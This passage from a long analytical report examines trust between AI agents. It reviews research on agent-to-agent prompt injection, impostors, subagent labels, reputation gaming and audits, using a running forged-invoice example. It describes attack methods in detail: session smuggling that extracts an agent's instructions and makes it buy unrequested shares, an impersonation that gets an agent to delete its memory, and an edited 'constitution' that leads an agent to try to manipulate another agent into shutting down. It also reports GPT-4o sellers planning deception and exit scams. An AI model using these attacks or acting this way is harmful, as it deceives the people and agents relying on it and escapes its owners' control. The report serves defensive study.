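These totals are a poor measure of how often the models complied. The researchers wrote six versions of the instruction, ran each up to three times, and counted a model as vulnerable if even one of those runs (up to 18) succeeded. Adding up the versions that worked on each model gives a less dramatic comparison.

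| Route | Models that complied at least once | Share of all versions that worked | Claude 4 Opus | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 | about 74% | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Document | 15 of 18 | about 58% | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | about 81% | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

More versions worked through another agent than through the user on six models, fewer worked on five, and the same number worked on seven. The route made a large difference for the two Claude models, which were among the hardest to fool directly, but little or none for most of the others.

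The wording also differed between routes. In the first two, the command was surrounded by pushy instructions to act immediately and not ask for permission. In the third, the calling agent passed on only the command. Pushy wording can itself be a warning sign, so a model that refused the user but obeyed the other agent may have been reacting to the wording rather than the sender.

A smaller test supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave three of the models a tool intended only for checking network connections. The user and document routes still worked on all three, but the route through another agent worked on none, because the receiving agent picked out the network address it needed and ignored the rest. With a more flexible tool, the agent route worked on all three again. If the models simply trusted agents more than users, then with the narrow tool the agent route should have worked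 at least as well as the user route.

### Trust in a peer or obedience to a role

Lupinacci and colleagues gave the receiving agent instructions that included the sentence "You are invoked by other agents to complete specific operations." They also told it to work efficiently and securely, but gave it no rule about what to refuse. They kept the instructions short to measure the models' built-in resistance. The agent's whole job was therefore to do what other agents asked, so obedience to that role could explain its compliance as easily as trust in the sender. The experiment did not include sending the same agent the same bare command with a user named as the sender, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

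Other work suggests that rank matters even when every participant is an agent. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had one agent ask another for something the second should have refused, and varied which of them had the higher status. Agents complied more often when they had the lower status. The requester was an AI system in both cases, so the difference came from its authority rather than from a general trust in other AI systems.

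Who is asking may also make little difference to whether an agent helps. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents that shared a channel and took up requests they saw there. When the researchers told agents to send requests only to administrators, the requesters obeyed, but agents holding the resources still acted on requests they saw. Restricting what these agents could take on worked better than restricting where requests went. For the payments agent, a rule about which payments it may make would therefore be more useful than a rule about whose requests to follow.

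The model can also be wrong about who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that when a text's style suggested one source and the markers around it suggested another, style had more influence on how models internally represented the source. An attacker who writes like a user can therefore gain some of a user's authority without forging any credentials. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent caught an impostor in one channel by checking the user ID, but then accepted the same false name in a different channel.

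### Closer tests on newer models

The models that Lupinacci and colleagues tested are now more than a year old. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested some of those models' successors on a milder kind of compliance. After a model correctly answered a question about a short fictional story, it received a message arguing for the wrong answer, and the researchers recorded whether it switched.

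Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never gave in to another agent's unsupported assertion, and GPT-5.5 did so 1% of the time. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave in 58% of the time. Age doesn't fully explain the difference, since Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave in 38% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%.

The researchers also compared claims attributed to a peer with claims attributed to an expert. The table shows how many of 180 answers each model changed from right to wrong. For the first two columns of results, the model could no longer see the story. For the last column, the model could see the story, and the expert also cited support for the claim.

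| Model | Peer, story hidden | Expert, story hidden | Expert, story visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 18 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82 | 118 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78 | 176 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 175 | 170 | 90 |

The expert label swayed most models when they had nothing to check the claim against. Of the 13 models tested with the story in view, 12 never changed a correct answer. This is one of the clearest signs that who is asking can matter and that good evidence can largely cancel the effect.

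Wang and Mannby found that how a report arrived had a separate effect. Models adopted the same false report in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as the result of work they had delegated, but in 18 of 39 when it arrived as a message from a peer. This suggests the payments agent would be more likely to accept the purchasing agent's account number if it had asked for it than if the purchasing agent had sent it unprompted.

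Changing an answer about a story is much less serious than running a harmful program or sending money. The agents in *Under the Influence* (2026) took actions closer to these, navigating websites and merging code while receiving advice. Malicious advice significantly lowered their performance, and the models tested included recent ones such as Grok 4.5. But the study compared them with agents that received no advice, so it cannot separate the effect of the adviser's identity from the effect of the advice itself.

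### Changing the labels on subagents

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied the sender's label in tasks where agents could do damage. An orchestrator, an agent that divides up a job and delegates the parts, had to choose one of four subagents to act because it could not change any files itself. One subagent had a dangerous private goal, which was to ignore a risk, follow an attacker's plan or seek more authority. The other three served the user.

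Before choosing, the orchestrator saw a list of the four subagents. Depending on the task, the list showed each subagent's model, its tier (a top model or a cheaper one), or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. The researchers used true labels in some tasks, swapped or reversed them in others, and hid them in the rest. They built 1,890 tasks from 30 risky scenarios and collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 pairings of a model with a harness, the software that runs the agents.

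The table gives results for the eight orchestrators that ran under one harness, OpenCode.

| Change to the labels | What the orchestrator did | True labels | Altered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family reversed | Obtained the risky subagent's response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Family reversed | Gave the risky subagent part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Family reversed | Let its response govern the action taken | 18.1% | 25.3% |
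| Models exchanged | Gave the risky subagent part of the work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Models exchanged | Adopted its advice despite contrary evidence | 58.0% | 69.9% |
| Tier reversed | Called the risky subagent first | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| Tier reversed | Let the risky subagent carry out the action | 14.6% | 18.5% |

Labels had their largest effect on which subagents the orchestrator heard from. Reversing the family labels increased how often it heard from the risky subagent by 49 percentage points, but increased that subagent's control over the final action by only 7 points.

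Even these differences may not come from the labels alone. Each scenario had 63 tasks, exactly enough for one task per combination of seven ways of showing identity, three risky goals and three rules about how many subagents to consult. That was too few to repeat each combination with all four sets of models that the researchers placed behind the labels. In the examples that Mao and colleagues describe, the set of models changes together with the label. In one example, all four subagents ran the same model and carried the same false family label, so the label could not have singled out the risky one. The direction of the effects is consistent with trust in a name, but their size is uncertain.

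Orchestrators also did not always favour their own model family. When evidence contradicted the risky advice, orchestrators preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from the same model family, but in only 3.3% after a correction from another family.

### What trust in a label does to safety

When another subagent contradicted the risky advice, orchestrators still acted on it in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 systems. This figure covers a small group of runs, because orchestrators often received no contrary evidence. When they could choose how many subagents to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any response. Requiring them to consult all four reduced this to 48.8%.

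Consulting more subagents reduced the adoption of unsafe advice much more than it reduced the spread of risk. In tasks where at least one response was unsafe, orchestrators adopted unsafe advice 63.8% of the time when they chose whom to consult and 33.5% when they consulted all four subagents. The share of tasks in which the risk spread further fell by only about five percentage points. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when a correction arrived before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it arrived later.

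Keeping a risky subagent in charge did not always lead to a high harm score. Kimi K2.6 followed the contradicted advice every time, yet its harm score of 13.6 was the second lowest of the eight orchestrators under OpenCode. GPT-5.6 Sol followed it 48.6% of the time and scored 20.5. A company therefore cannot conclude from a low rate of losses that its agents weigh evidence well.

The researchers tried three defences on one model, Minimax M3. The table shows the harm score at the end of the task, and a higher score means more harm.

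| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels proved genuine | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Hiding the labels made the orchestrator better at noticing risks under all three harnesses but reduced final harm under only one. Proving that the labels were genuine raised the harm score under all three, although the rise of 0.2 under OpenClaw is too small to mean much. Mao and colleagues explain that proof makes a label more persuasive without making the subagent behind it safer.

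This supports the worry that stronger authentication could make the payments agent less careful, although one model tested in three harnesses is weak evidence that this holds generally. It does justify having ordinary software verify the sender and hiding the sender's name from the model that judges the payment.

### Telling an agent how much to trust

Another approach is to set the level of trust directly. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, did this in 19 scenes set in companies, on a deep-sea expedition and in a colony on Mars. One agent held sensitive information and another needed help with a task. The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. In one scene, the first agent's instructions said either that it did not trust an employee at all or that it trusted them very much. The researchers collected 1,488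 conversations using four models and three frameworks for running agents.

Their first measure is the over-exposure rate, the share of conversations in which the keeper reveals more than the task needs:

over-exposure rate = conversations with excess disclosure / all conversations

The second, authorization drift, measures how much this rate varies with trust. If E(τ) is the over-exposure rate at trust level τ, Ē is the average rate and the three levels count equally:

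authorization drift = [(E(0.1) − Ē)² + (E(0.5) − Ē)² + (E(0.9) − Ē)²] / 3

For Llama 3 8B, the disclosure rates at the three trust levels were 0.05, 0.22 and 0.71. Their average is about 0.327, and their variance, which is the drift, is 0.0783. A drift of zero would mean that trust made no difference to disclosure. The table shows the results under one framework, AgentScope.

| Model | Over-exposure at low, default and high trust | Authorization drift | Reported task success |
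|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05, 0.34, 0.41 | 0.0243 | Rises; no figures |
| DeepSeek | 0.12, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.0268 | Rises; no figures |
| Qwen | 0.13, 0.37, 0.56 | 0.0310 | Rises; no figures |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.05, 0.22, 0.71 | 0.0783 | 0.05, 0.22, 0.71 |

Xu and colleagues interpret these results as showing that trust makes agents both more successful and less safe, which is the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox that Nipu and colleagues responded to. The evidence covers only the loss of safety, because Xu and colleagues give no separate measurement showing that trust helped agents finish their tasks. Their success figures for Llama are the same numbers as its over-exposure rates, and the graph they cite for success plots over-exposure.

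Authorization drift doesn't show whether a model revealed more or less as trust rose, or how much it disclosed overall. With DeepSeek, AutoGen had the lowest drift of the three frameworks, at 0.0068, but it disclosed too much in about 38% of conversations even at low trust, and about 56% at high trust.

A larger problem is that the experiment's design partly determines its result. The trust level was meant to control how strictly the keeper guarded information and how much detail it gave, so higher trust directly loosened the rules. In one scene, a warehouse full of gold catches fire and the manager cannot move the gold alone. In the AgentScope runs, DeepSeek and GPT never gave the employee the password at low trust and always did at the two higher levels. The strict scoring rule counts sharing the password as over-exposure, though many managers would consider it sensible in a fire.

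The experiment therefore shows that models act on a statement about trust, but it doesn't show that they trust other agents without being told to. The result is still useful to a developer who might write "you can rely on the purchasing agent" in the payments agent's instructions. Adding a second agent to supervise disclosures reduced Llama's over-exposure rate at high trust from 0.71 to 0.36.

### Agents that are wary of their peers

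Labelling other participants as members of a different group can make agents less likely to go along with them. In Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani's *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), 12 open-weight models answered questions after seeing seven other participants give the same wrong answer. Without group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.7% when the others belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to a different one. Models resisted the other group most when the labels were arbitrary. Those assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong answer from "Group Green" 4.2% of the time.

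The models were right to resist in these tests, but they did so without checking anything, and they can discount a correct answer just as easily. When one participant from the other group gave the right answer, models followed their own group's wrong answer 21.4% of the time, more often than when nobody dissented. Models might therefore examine a forged invoice more closely if it came from a purchasing agent with an unfamiliar label, but they might also ignore an unfamiliar agent that reported the fraud.

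Asking the models to reason step by step reduced their conformity to 6.7% without group labels. With labels, the rate was 8.1% for the model's own group and 5.6% for the other group, and neither differed significantly from the rate without labels. Most of the favouritism in this experiment therefore came from answers given without step-by-step reasoning.

Wang and Mannby also found signs of wariness. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered again with the story hidden, it got 25 of 180 questions wrong if no one else spoke, but only 1 if a peer argued for the wrong answer. The peer's claim seems to have made the model keep its first answer.

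Identity can also influence an agent that never mentions it in its messages. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes 40 sessions in which a Claude Opus agent could give surplus resources to another agent running the same model. It did so in 27 of them. The other agent's model came up in summaries of the giving agent's reasoning in 21 sessions, but in its visible messages in only one. An audit of the messages alone would have missed nearly all of these references.

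### When checking is nobody's job

Agents may also fail to check because each one treats checking as another agent's responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this with five of Anthropic's Claude models and no hostile agents. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

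The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only about 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Claude Opus 4.1.

Another model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the models, the single agent's programs caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than the teams'. The difference fell to 18.4 points when the researchers accounted for testing, and to 16.8 when they also accounted for noticing the harm. Adding attempts to fix it reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so the three behaviours together statistically explained 84%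 of the gap.

That figure does not prove that the missing checks caused the gap, because the researchers did not assign them at random. The model reading the transcripts also knew how each program had performed, which could have affected its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

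Changing the team's duties gives stronger evidence. In the sepsis task, the researchers made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. Teams with a safety lead scored 26.4 percentage points higher than ordinary teams and slightly higher than the single agent, though the benefit varied between models. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work. The most dependable arrangement combined a safety lead with written safety requirements.

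Trust could be a factor here too, since a coder may skip a test because it believes the others have done good work. But all the agents in a team ran the same model, and nobody changed their labels. Srinivasan and colleagues improved safety by changing who was responsible, while Mao and colleagues saw behaviour change when the displayed identities changed. Responsibility and displayed identity probably both affect behaviour, but neither experiment varied them independently to test which has the stronger effect.

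If trust is the problem, hiding the purchasing agent's name should make the payments agent more careful. If responsibility is the problem, hiding the name will do little, and the company should make one agent responsible for confirming every new account and let it stop the payment.

The responsible agent also needs evidence to check claims against. In Wang and Mannby's tests of Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 accepted forged records in 1 of 180 trials when it searched the files itself, and in 75 when it delegated the search to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Delegating to another copy of Opus 5 produced no errors in 180 trials, so delegation alone did not cause the errors.

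In a separate simulation, five models wrote up another agent's conclusions without seeing the source it had used. When that agent had been fooled, they repeated its mistake in 751 of 757 trials. When they were given the source, they made no mistakes in 780 trials. The repeated mistakes aren't evidence of special trust in the other agent, because the models had little reason to doubt it without the source. A payments agent that receives only a sum and an account number likewise has little reason to doubt the request.

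## What a clean record says about the next request

A payments agent that knows little about a request may still know how the sender's earlier requests turned out. The purchasing agent has sent 300 requests, all correct. Suppose this record is accurate, with no invented ratings or hidden failures. The more closely the next request, for $48,000, resembles the earlier ones, the more confidence the record justifies.

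### The favourable case

If requests fail at a constant rate p, and the outcome of one doesn't affect another, the chance of n requests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would give the observed run less than a 5% chance. The highest value that survives comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 300 clean requests, the upper limit is about 3/300, or 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three", for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who might otherwise assume that a complication they have never seen never happens.

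A 1% limit on the failure rate is good enough for routine payments. If a failed payment loses $200, failures at that rate cost an average of at most $2 per request, which is probably less than the cost of having a clerk check each one. On a $48,000 payment, the expected loss at that rate is $480, so a phone call to the supplier would be worth making even if the record were as informative as possible. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean requests.

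According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, the rule requires independent events with two possible outcomes and a constant probability. An agent's past requests can easily fail to be independent. If 290 of the 300 requests paid the same supplier at the same account, and that account was right the first time, it was right every time, so the 290 successes provide little more evidence than one. A constant probability also requires the next request to be as risky as the earlier ones, but it is a large payment to a new account, while the earlier ones were small payments to known accounts.

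### An agent that waits for a large request

The purchasing agent works for the company and has no use for stolen money. The same record is weaker evidence that an outside supplier's agent is honest, because its owner may have sent 300 honest invoices to get a false one paid.

Suppose 5% of suppliers' agents have owners with such a plan, and honest agents make a mistake once in 1,000 requests. A strategic agent makes no mistakes until the large request, so it is certain to have a clean record after 300. An honest agent has one with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.741. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an agent with 300 clean requests is strategic is:

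0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.741) ≈ 0.066

The clean record has raised the probability that the agent is strategic from 5% to 6.6%. After 3,000 clean requests it would be about 51%, since only about 5% of honest agents would get that far without a mistake. A strategic agent could bring the probability back towards 5% by making a few small errors on purpose. A clean record would lower the probability only if strategic agents did worse than honest ones on small requests, and their owners have good reason to prevent that.

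Records are much better at exposing carelessness. An agent that makes a mistake once in 50 requests has only a 0.2% chance of getting through 300 without one.

A long-known trick in online selling is to earn a good reputation on cheap sales and cheat on expensive ones. Researchers call this value imbalance. *ReputationPro* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a seller who delivers 198 phone SIM cards at $1 each and cheats on two iPhones at $700 each. The seller's score is 0.99, although only $198 of the $1,598 that buyers spent, or 12%, went on goods they received as promised. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an AI agent could similarly inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

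Language models can come up with such plans on their own. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had ten sellers and ten buyers, all running GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. Sellers could advertise a poor product as a good one, and buyers found out only after paying. When the researchers asked the sellers about their plans, every seller intended to exploit the end of the game, when bad ratings no longer matter. The answers showed an intention to return under a new identity in 63% of cases and to use value imbalance in 23%.

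The researchers had told the sellers that profit was their only objective and that they could advertise any quality, so these plans are not very surprising. Only about 46 of 357 sales (13%) were deceptive, even though deception was the most profitable choice on every sale. The experiment shows that a model given a profit motive can find the strategy, but it doesn't measure how many real agents would use it, so the 5% in the calculation is an assumption.

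### When honesty stops paying

An owner who never planned to cheat may still be tempted when a large enough sum comes along. Suppose honest dealing with the company earns a supplier a profit of v in each period, and the supplier values a dollar in the next period at δ dollars today. If cheating ends the relationship, the supplier gives up:

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv / (1 − δ)

With v = $100 and δ = 0.99, this comes to $9,900. Honesty pays only if the extra gain from cheating is no larger than that, and here the gain is $48,000, nearly five times as much. The formula doesn't include past requests, so the 300 clean ones help only if they raise v by bringing in more business.

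With δ at 0.99, staying honest is worth up to 99 times a normal period's profit. The company could worry less about a $48,000 invoice from a supplier that earns $485 a period from its orders. A supplier that earns $100 a period would also have reason to stay honest if δ were 0.998. The company can estimate v from its own orders, but it can only guess at δ, which drops if the supplier runs short of cash or decides to close. Lei and colleagues cite research by Cabral and Hortaçsu in which negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before the sellers left the site.

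A better reputation can even increase the temptation to cheat. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent whose reputation brings in business. As its reputation improves, it has more future income to lose, but customers also entrust it with more money. The paper proves that temptation grows if the amount the agent could take rises fast enough compared with the value of its future business. The supplier's agent is an extreme case, because 300 honest invoices may persuade the company to pay a $48,000 invoice while the usual profit stays at $100.

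In their model, an agent also has more reason to cheat if much of its reputation survives the offence. Under the simple score described earlier, one failure after 300 successes leaves an agent at 0.993, so a partner that looked only at the score would hardly punish a $48,000 fraud.

All this depends on good conduct earning future business, which isn't guaranteed when the partners are language models. In the games in *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation between models, models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history. Reputation information also sustained cooperation significantly less well than repeated play did. Trade differs from these games, but a company should not assume that its agents will reward a good record just because they can see it.

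### Trust built within one conversation

A malicious agent may be able to gain another agent's trust in a single conversation, without months of good behaviour. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling, which exploits the memory that two agents keep of their conversation.

In the demonstration, a user asked a financial assistant for market news, and the assistant delegated the job to a malicious research assistant. Before delivering the news, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant answered them, gradually disclosing its instructions, its tools and its earlier conversation with the user. In a second demonstration, the research assistant slipped in its own instructions, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. The user then received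 the news as expected and, in an ordinary chat window, would have seen nothing else.

The attack exploits the trust between agents and could work over any protocol that keeps earlier messages. Palo Alto Networks says it does not reveal any vulnerability in A2A, the protocol the agents used. The company recommends signed Agent Cards to guard against impostors but notes that they do not prevent someone from subverting a trusted agent.

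The company sells protection against such attacks and had not seen this one used outside testing. It describes two successes but gives no success rate and no comparison in which the research assistant gave the same instructions immediately. The demonstrations show that a rogue agent can steer another over several exchanges, but they don't show how much the friendly start contributed. Good exchanges within one conversation are weak evidence. Five in a row rule out only failure rates above about 45%, and a malicious agent can produce five in seconds.

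### An honest sender with a forged invoice

The financial assistant in these tests was not malicious, and a perfect record would not have shown that another agent was misleading it. The purchasing agent's record has the same weakness, because it covers only the invoices the agent received, and perhaps all of those were real. If one invoice in 1,000 is forged, there is a 74% chance that all 300 were real. In that case the agent has never had to spot a forgery, and its record cannot show whether it would.

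The company could test the agent by sending it forged invoices, much as employers send staff fake phishing emails. If the agent caught 30 out of 30, the upper limit on its failure rate with similar forgeries would be about 10%. A real forger could still use a better method than the company had thought of.

Even after a fraud, the wrong agent's score may drop. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that a trustworthy agent can have its reputation unfairly damaged for carrying out a person's malicious instructions. Similarly, the company might mark down the purchasing agent and replace it with one with a spotless record that would believe the same invoice.

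An agent's model or prompt can also change while its name and record stay the same. If the agent made 260 of its 300 requests before its model changed, only 40 came from the agent as it is now, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 7.5%. The change may be deliberate. Palo Alto Networks lists attacks in which an update to a trusted agent's Agent Card or program makes it malicious.

### Separate records and rising limits

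Defenders of reputation accept many of these points but reply that companies should use records more carefully. One way is to keep separate records by task and value, which addresses agents that practise on small requests. Zhang and colleagues calculate three scores for each proposed purchase. The first covers the seller's sales of the same product, the second its sales in a wider product category, and the third all its sales. The second and third count only sales within a chosen price range and period. The seller of SIM cards has cheated on both of its phone sales, so it has the worst possible record for phones.

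The 300 small payments would not count towards the $48,000 request, so the company would have no relevant record. It would have to treat the sender as a newcomer to large payments, which is accurate. Dividing the record also leaves less evidence in each category. If the 300 requests fell evenly into ten categories, each would have 30, and the upper limit in each would be about 10%. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the buyer widen the category, for instance from one camera to all cameras of that brand. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes context-based scores for language-model agents too, because their reliability varies with the kind of task.

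Another reply is to start with small stakes and raise them slowly. *Starting Small and Commitment* analyses long-term partnerships in which neither side knows whether the other is trustworthy. In the most efficient arrangements, the partners generally start with little at stake and raise the stakes over time, and the untrustworthy ones soon reveal themselves. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* reaches a similar conclusion for a three-period game, in which an agent has no reason to protect its reputation if the stakes are high enough at the start. A grant summary on Grantome compares this with arms treaties, in which countries usually agree on small reductions first so that an early betrayal does little damage.

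If the largest payment the company has verified for a supplier is $4,200, and each verified payment at the limit raises the limit by 10%, the supplier would need 26 such payments before it could request $48,000. An impatient cheat would give up or steal a smaller sum, but a patient one would eventually reach $48,000. The limit therefore also needs a ceiling that no record can raise. In the earlier example, the ceiling would be $9,900, the point at which cheating becomes worth more than the supplier's future business.

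For a larger payment, the supplier could put up a deposit that it forfeits if it cheats. The deposit would have to be at least $38,100, the difference between $9,900 and $48,000. Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also make honest work less profitable, because they tie up money. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends caps on transaction value for low-trust agents but would let agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. If those agents also handle the largest sums, this removes supervision where the temptation to cheat may be greatest.

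*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) uses a simulated market to test how well limits tied to value work. In one system, buyers used the Beta scores described earlier, which count every sale equally. In the other, a seller needed enough "trust units" to cover the value of each sale, lost them if it cheated and gained more if it was honest. The table shows the average profit of a cheating seller as a percentage of an honest seller's, so a figure above 100% means cheating was more profitable.

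| Seller's strategy | Beta scores | Trust units |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat at random on half of sales | 62.9% | 0.0% |
| Honest on small sales, cheat on large ones | 126.2% | 35.3% |
| Honest for 45 days, cheat for 15, then change name | 59.2% | 101.2% |
| Always cheat and keep changing name | 229.0% | 291.7% |

Tying trust to the value of the sale made value imbalance unprofitable. It failed against sellers that changed their names, because every newcomer received some free units. It also can't deter a seller about to leave the market, which has no further use for its units. Buyers in the simulation always reported honestly, so a real market would probably be easier to cheat.

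### Decay, resets and random audits

The forgetting factor described earlier helps when an agent's quality is slowly getting worse. With a factor of 0.99, however, even a flawless record never counts for more than about 100 requests, so the upper limit on the failure rate stays near 3%. Forgetting is also too slow to help when the provider has just replaced the model.

A reset deals with sudden changes by starting a new record whenever the agent's model, instructions or tools change. The company can then recover some evidence quickly by running old invoices through the updated agent. This is practical for a company's own agents, but with an outside supplier it relies on the supplier reporting its changes, which a dishonest one would not do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds a "circuit breaker" that cancels an agent's permissions throughout the delegation chain if its score suddenly drops,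 but nothing would cause the score to drop before the first fraudulent payment.

Neither decay nor resets would expose a strategic agent that behaves perfectly until the large request. Random audits are more useful there because they change what cheating is worth. In a second version of the market run by Lei and colleagues, sellers could stake $8 on the claim that a product was good, and a buyer who doubted the claim could pay $1 to challenge it. An honest sale of a good product earned the seller $4. Passing off a poor product as good earned $6, minus the $8 stake if the buyer challenged. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, honesty pays better when:

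6 − 8p < 4, or p > 1/4

With this system in place, deceptive sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, and both sellers and buyers did better. The benefit was smaller when sellers faced a price war. Deceptive sales then averaged 9.8 without the stakes and 8.0 with them, a small difference given how much the five runs varied.

The same reasoning shows how often the company would need to audit its suppliers. Suppose only an audit before payment would reveal a fraud, and a supplier caught cheating loses $9,900 of future business. To deter a $1,000 fraud, the company would have to audit about 9% of such payments. To deter a $48,000 fraud, it would have to audit 83%, so it might as well audit them all.

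Audits do not deter the purchasing agent, which believes the forged invoice is real. They can catch the forgery if the auditor confirms the account with the real supplier, but an audit of one payment in ten would miss nine forgeries out of ten. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that the principal approve every high-value or irreversible transaction, and that contracts allow time to cancel large commitments. A cancellation period helps only if somebody notices the fraud before it ends. If the forger copied a genuine invoice, the first to notice may be the real supplier, who has no reason to complain until the payment is overdue.

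## Which safeguard would have stopped failures in running systems?

The forged invoice is an invented example, but in 2026 researchers found similar weaknesses in agents and tools that people were already running. The cases below are research findings, not reports of losses to criminals. In *Agents of Chaos*, the researchers did real damage, but to agents they had set up for the purpose. The other cases concern software that companies and governments had deployed.

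The researchers did not repeat their attacks with each safeguard in place, so any statement about what would have stopped a failure is an inference from how the system worked.

### An impostor in a new channel

In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks testing six agents, often by attacking them. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and could use email and Discord, a chat service. The agents could also run commands without restriction and rewrite their own instructions.

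A researcher repeatedly asked Ash, an agent they did not own, for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" in the same channel. Ash noticed the deception because a Discord user ID stays the same when the display name changes.

The researcher next opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, and it accepted the impostor as its owner based on the display name and the tone of the messages. On the impostor's orders, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of dealings with people. The impostor also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access.

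Proof of identity would have stopped this. The researchers suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions so that it can check the ID in every channel. This would work on Discord but is harder for an agent that uses several services, some of which may have no stable ID to check. Ordinary software should compare the IDs, since Ash did so in one channel but not in the other.

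The two attempts don't isolate the effect of the ID check, because Ash also had a record of earlier suspicious requests in the first channel but not in the second. That record may have prompted it to look at the ID. Sharing such a record between channels and tying it to the user ID might also have helped, although the impostor could have avoided it by opening a new account.

Limits on what the agent could do would have reduced the damage even if the impersonation had worked. The owner could have made it possible to erase the agent's memory or change its administrator only through a separate control panel that chat messages couldn't reach. A check of purpose would have been less certain to help, because owners do sometimes want to wipe an agent. Asking Chris through another channel would have shown whether the request was genuine.

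The case shows how an agent can accept a sender's name as proof of identity, which would be just as dangerous if the name were "purchasing agent". Because the impostor was human, the case is not evidence that agents trust other agents.

### A genuine sender with altered instructions

Another case in *Agents of Chaos* did involve messages between agents. A researcher who did not own Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the researcher could edit the document at any time.

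The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. One holiday required Ash to try to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher reminded Ash to check what day it was, Ash sent a manipulative email to an agent called Flux to try to shut it down. Ash also removed people from the server because the researcher had added them to a list of banned members. Ash shared the link with a third agent, Jarvis, without being told to.

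Flux and Jarvis could have correctly verified that these messages came from Ash, and a good record for Ash would only have made the messages more convincing. Signing the constitution itself would have been more useful. If the owner had signed an approved version, Ash's software could have rejected any later edit that lacked the owner's signature.

A rule requiring the owner's approval would have stopped Ash from removing people. A check of purpose looks more promising for the shutdown email, since shutting down for an invented holiday serves no task the agents shared. The researchers attribute the failure partly to Ash's inability to ask why it was following its rules or to detect that a hostile outsider was changing them.

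In a further test after the two weeks, a researcher again posed as Chris and told Ash about a made-up emergency involving a named person. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list and tried to publish it on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but an unrelated suspension prevented the post. The email did come from Ash. As with the forged invoice, the impersonation had happened one step earlier, where the recipients could not see it.

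### A public agent with a trusted account

Google's Agent Development Kit is software for building agents. Google keeps the code for its Python version in a public repository, where anyone can report a problem (an issue) or propose a change (a pull request). By June 2026, Google was using agents to help the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, handle issues and pull requests.

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report by the company Pillar Security, describes how an outsider could use one of these agents to start another. The first agent sorted pull requests from the public and could read, label and comment on them. The second agent could do more, and the repository's software started it only when someone with a trusted account posted a particular command.

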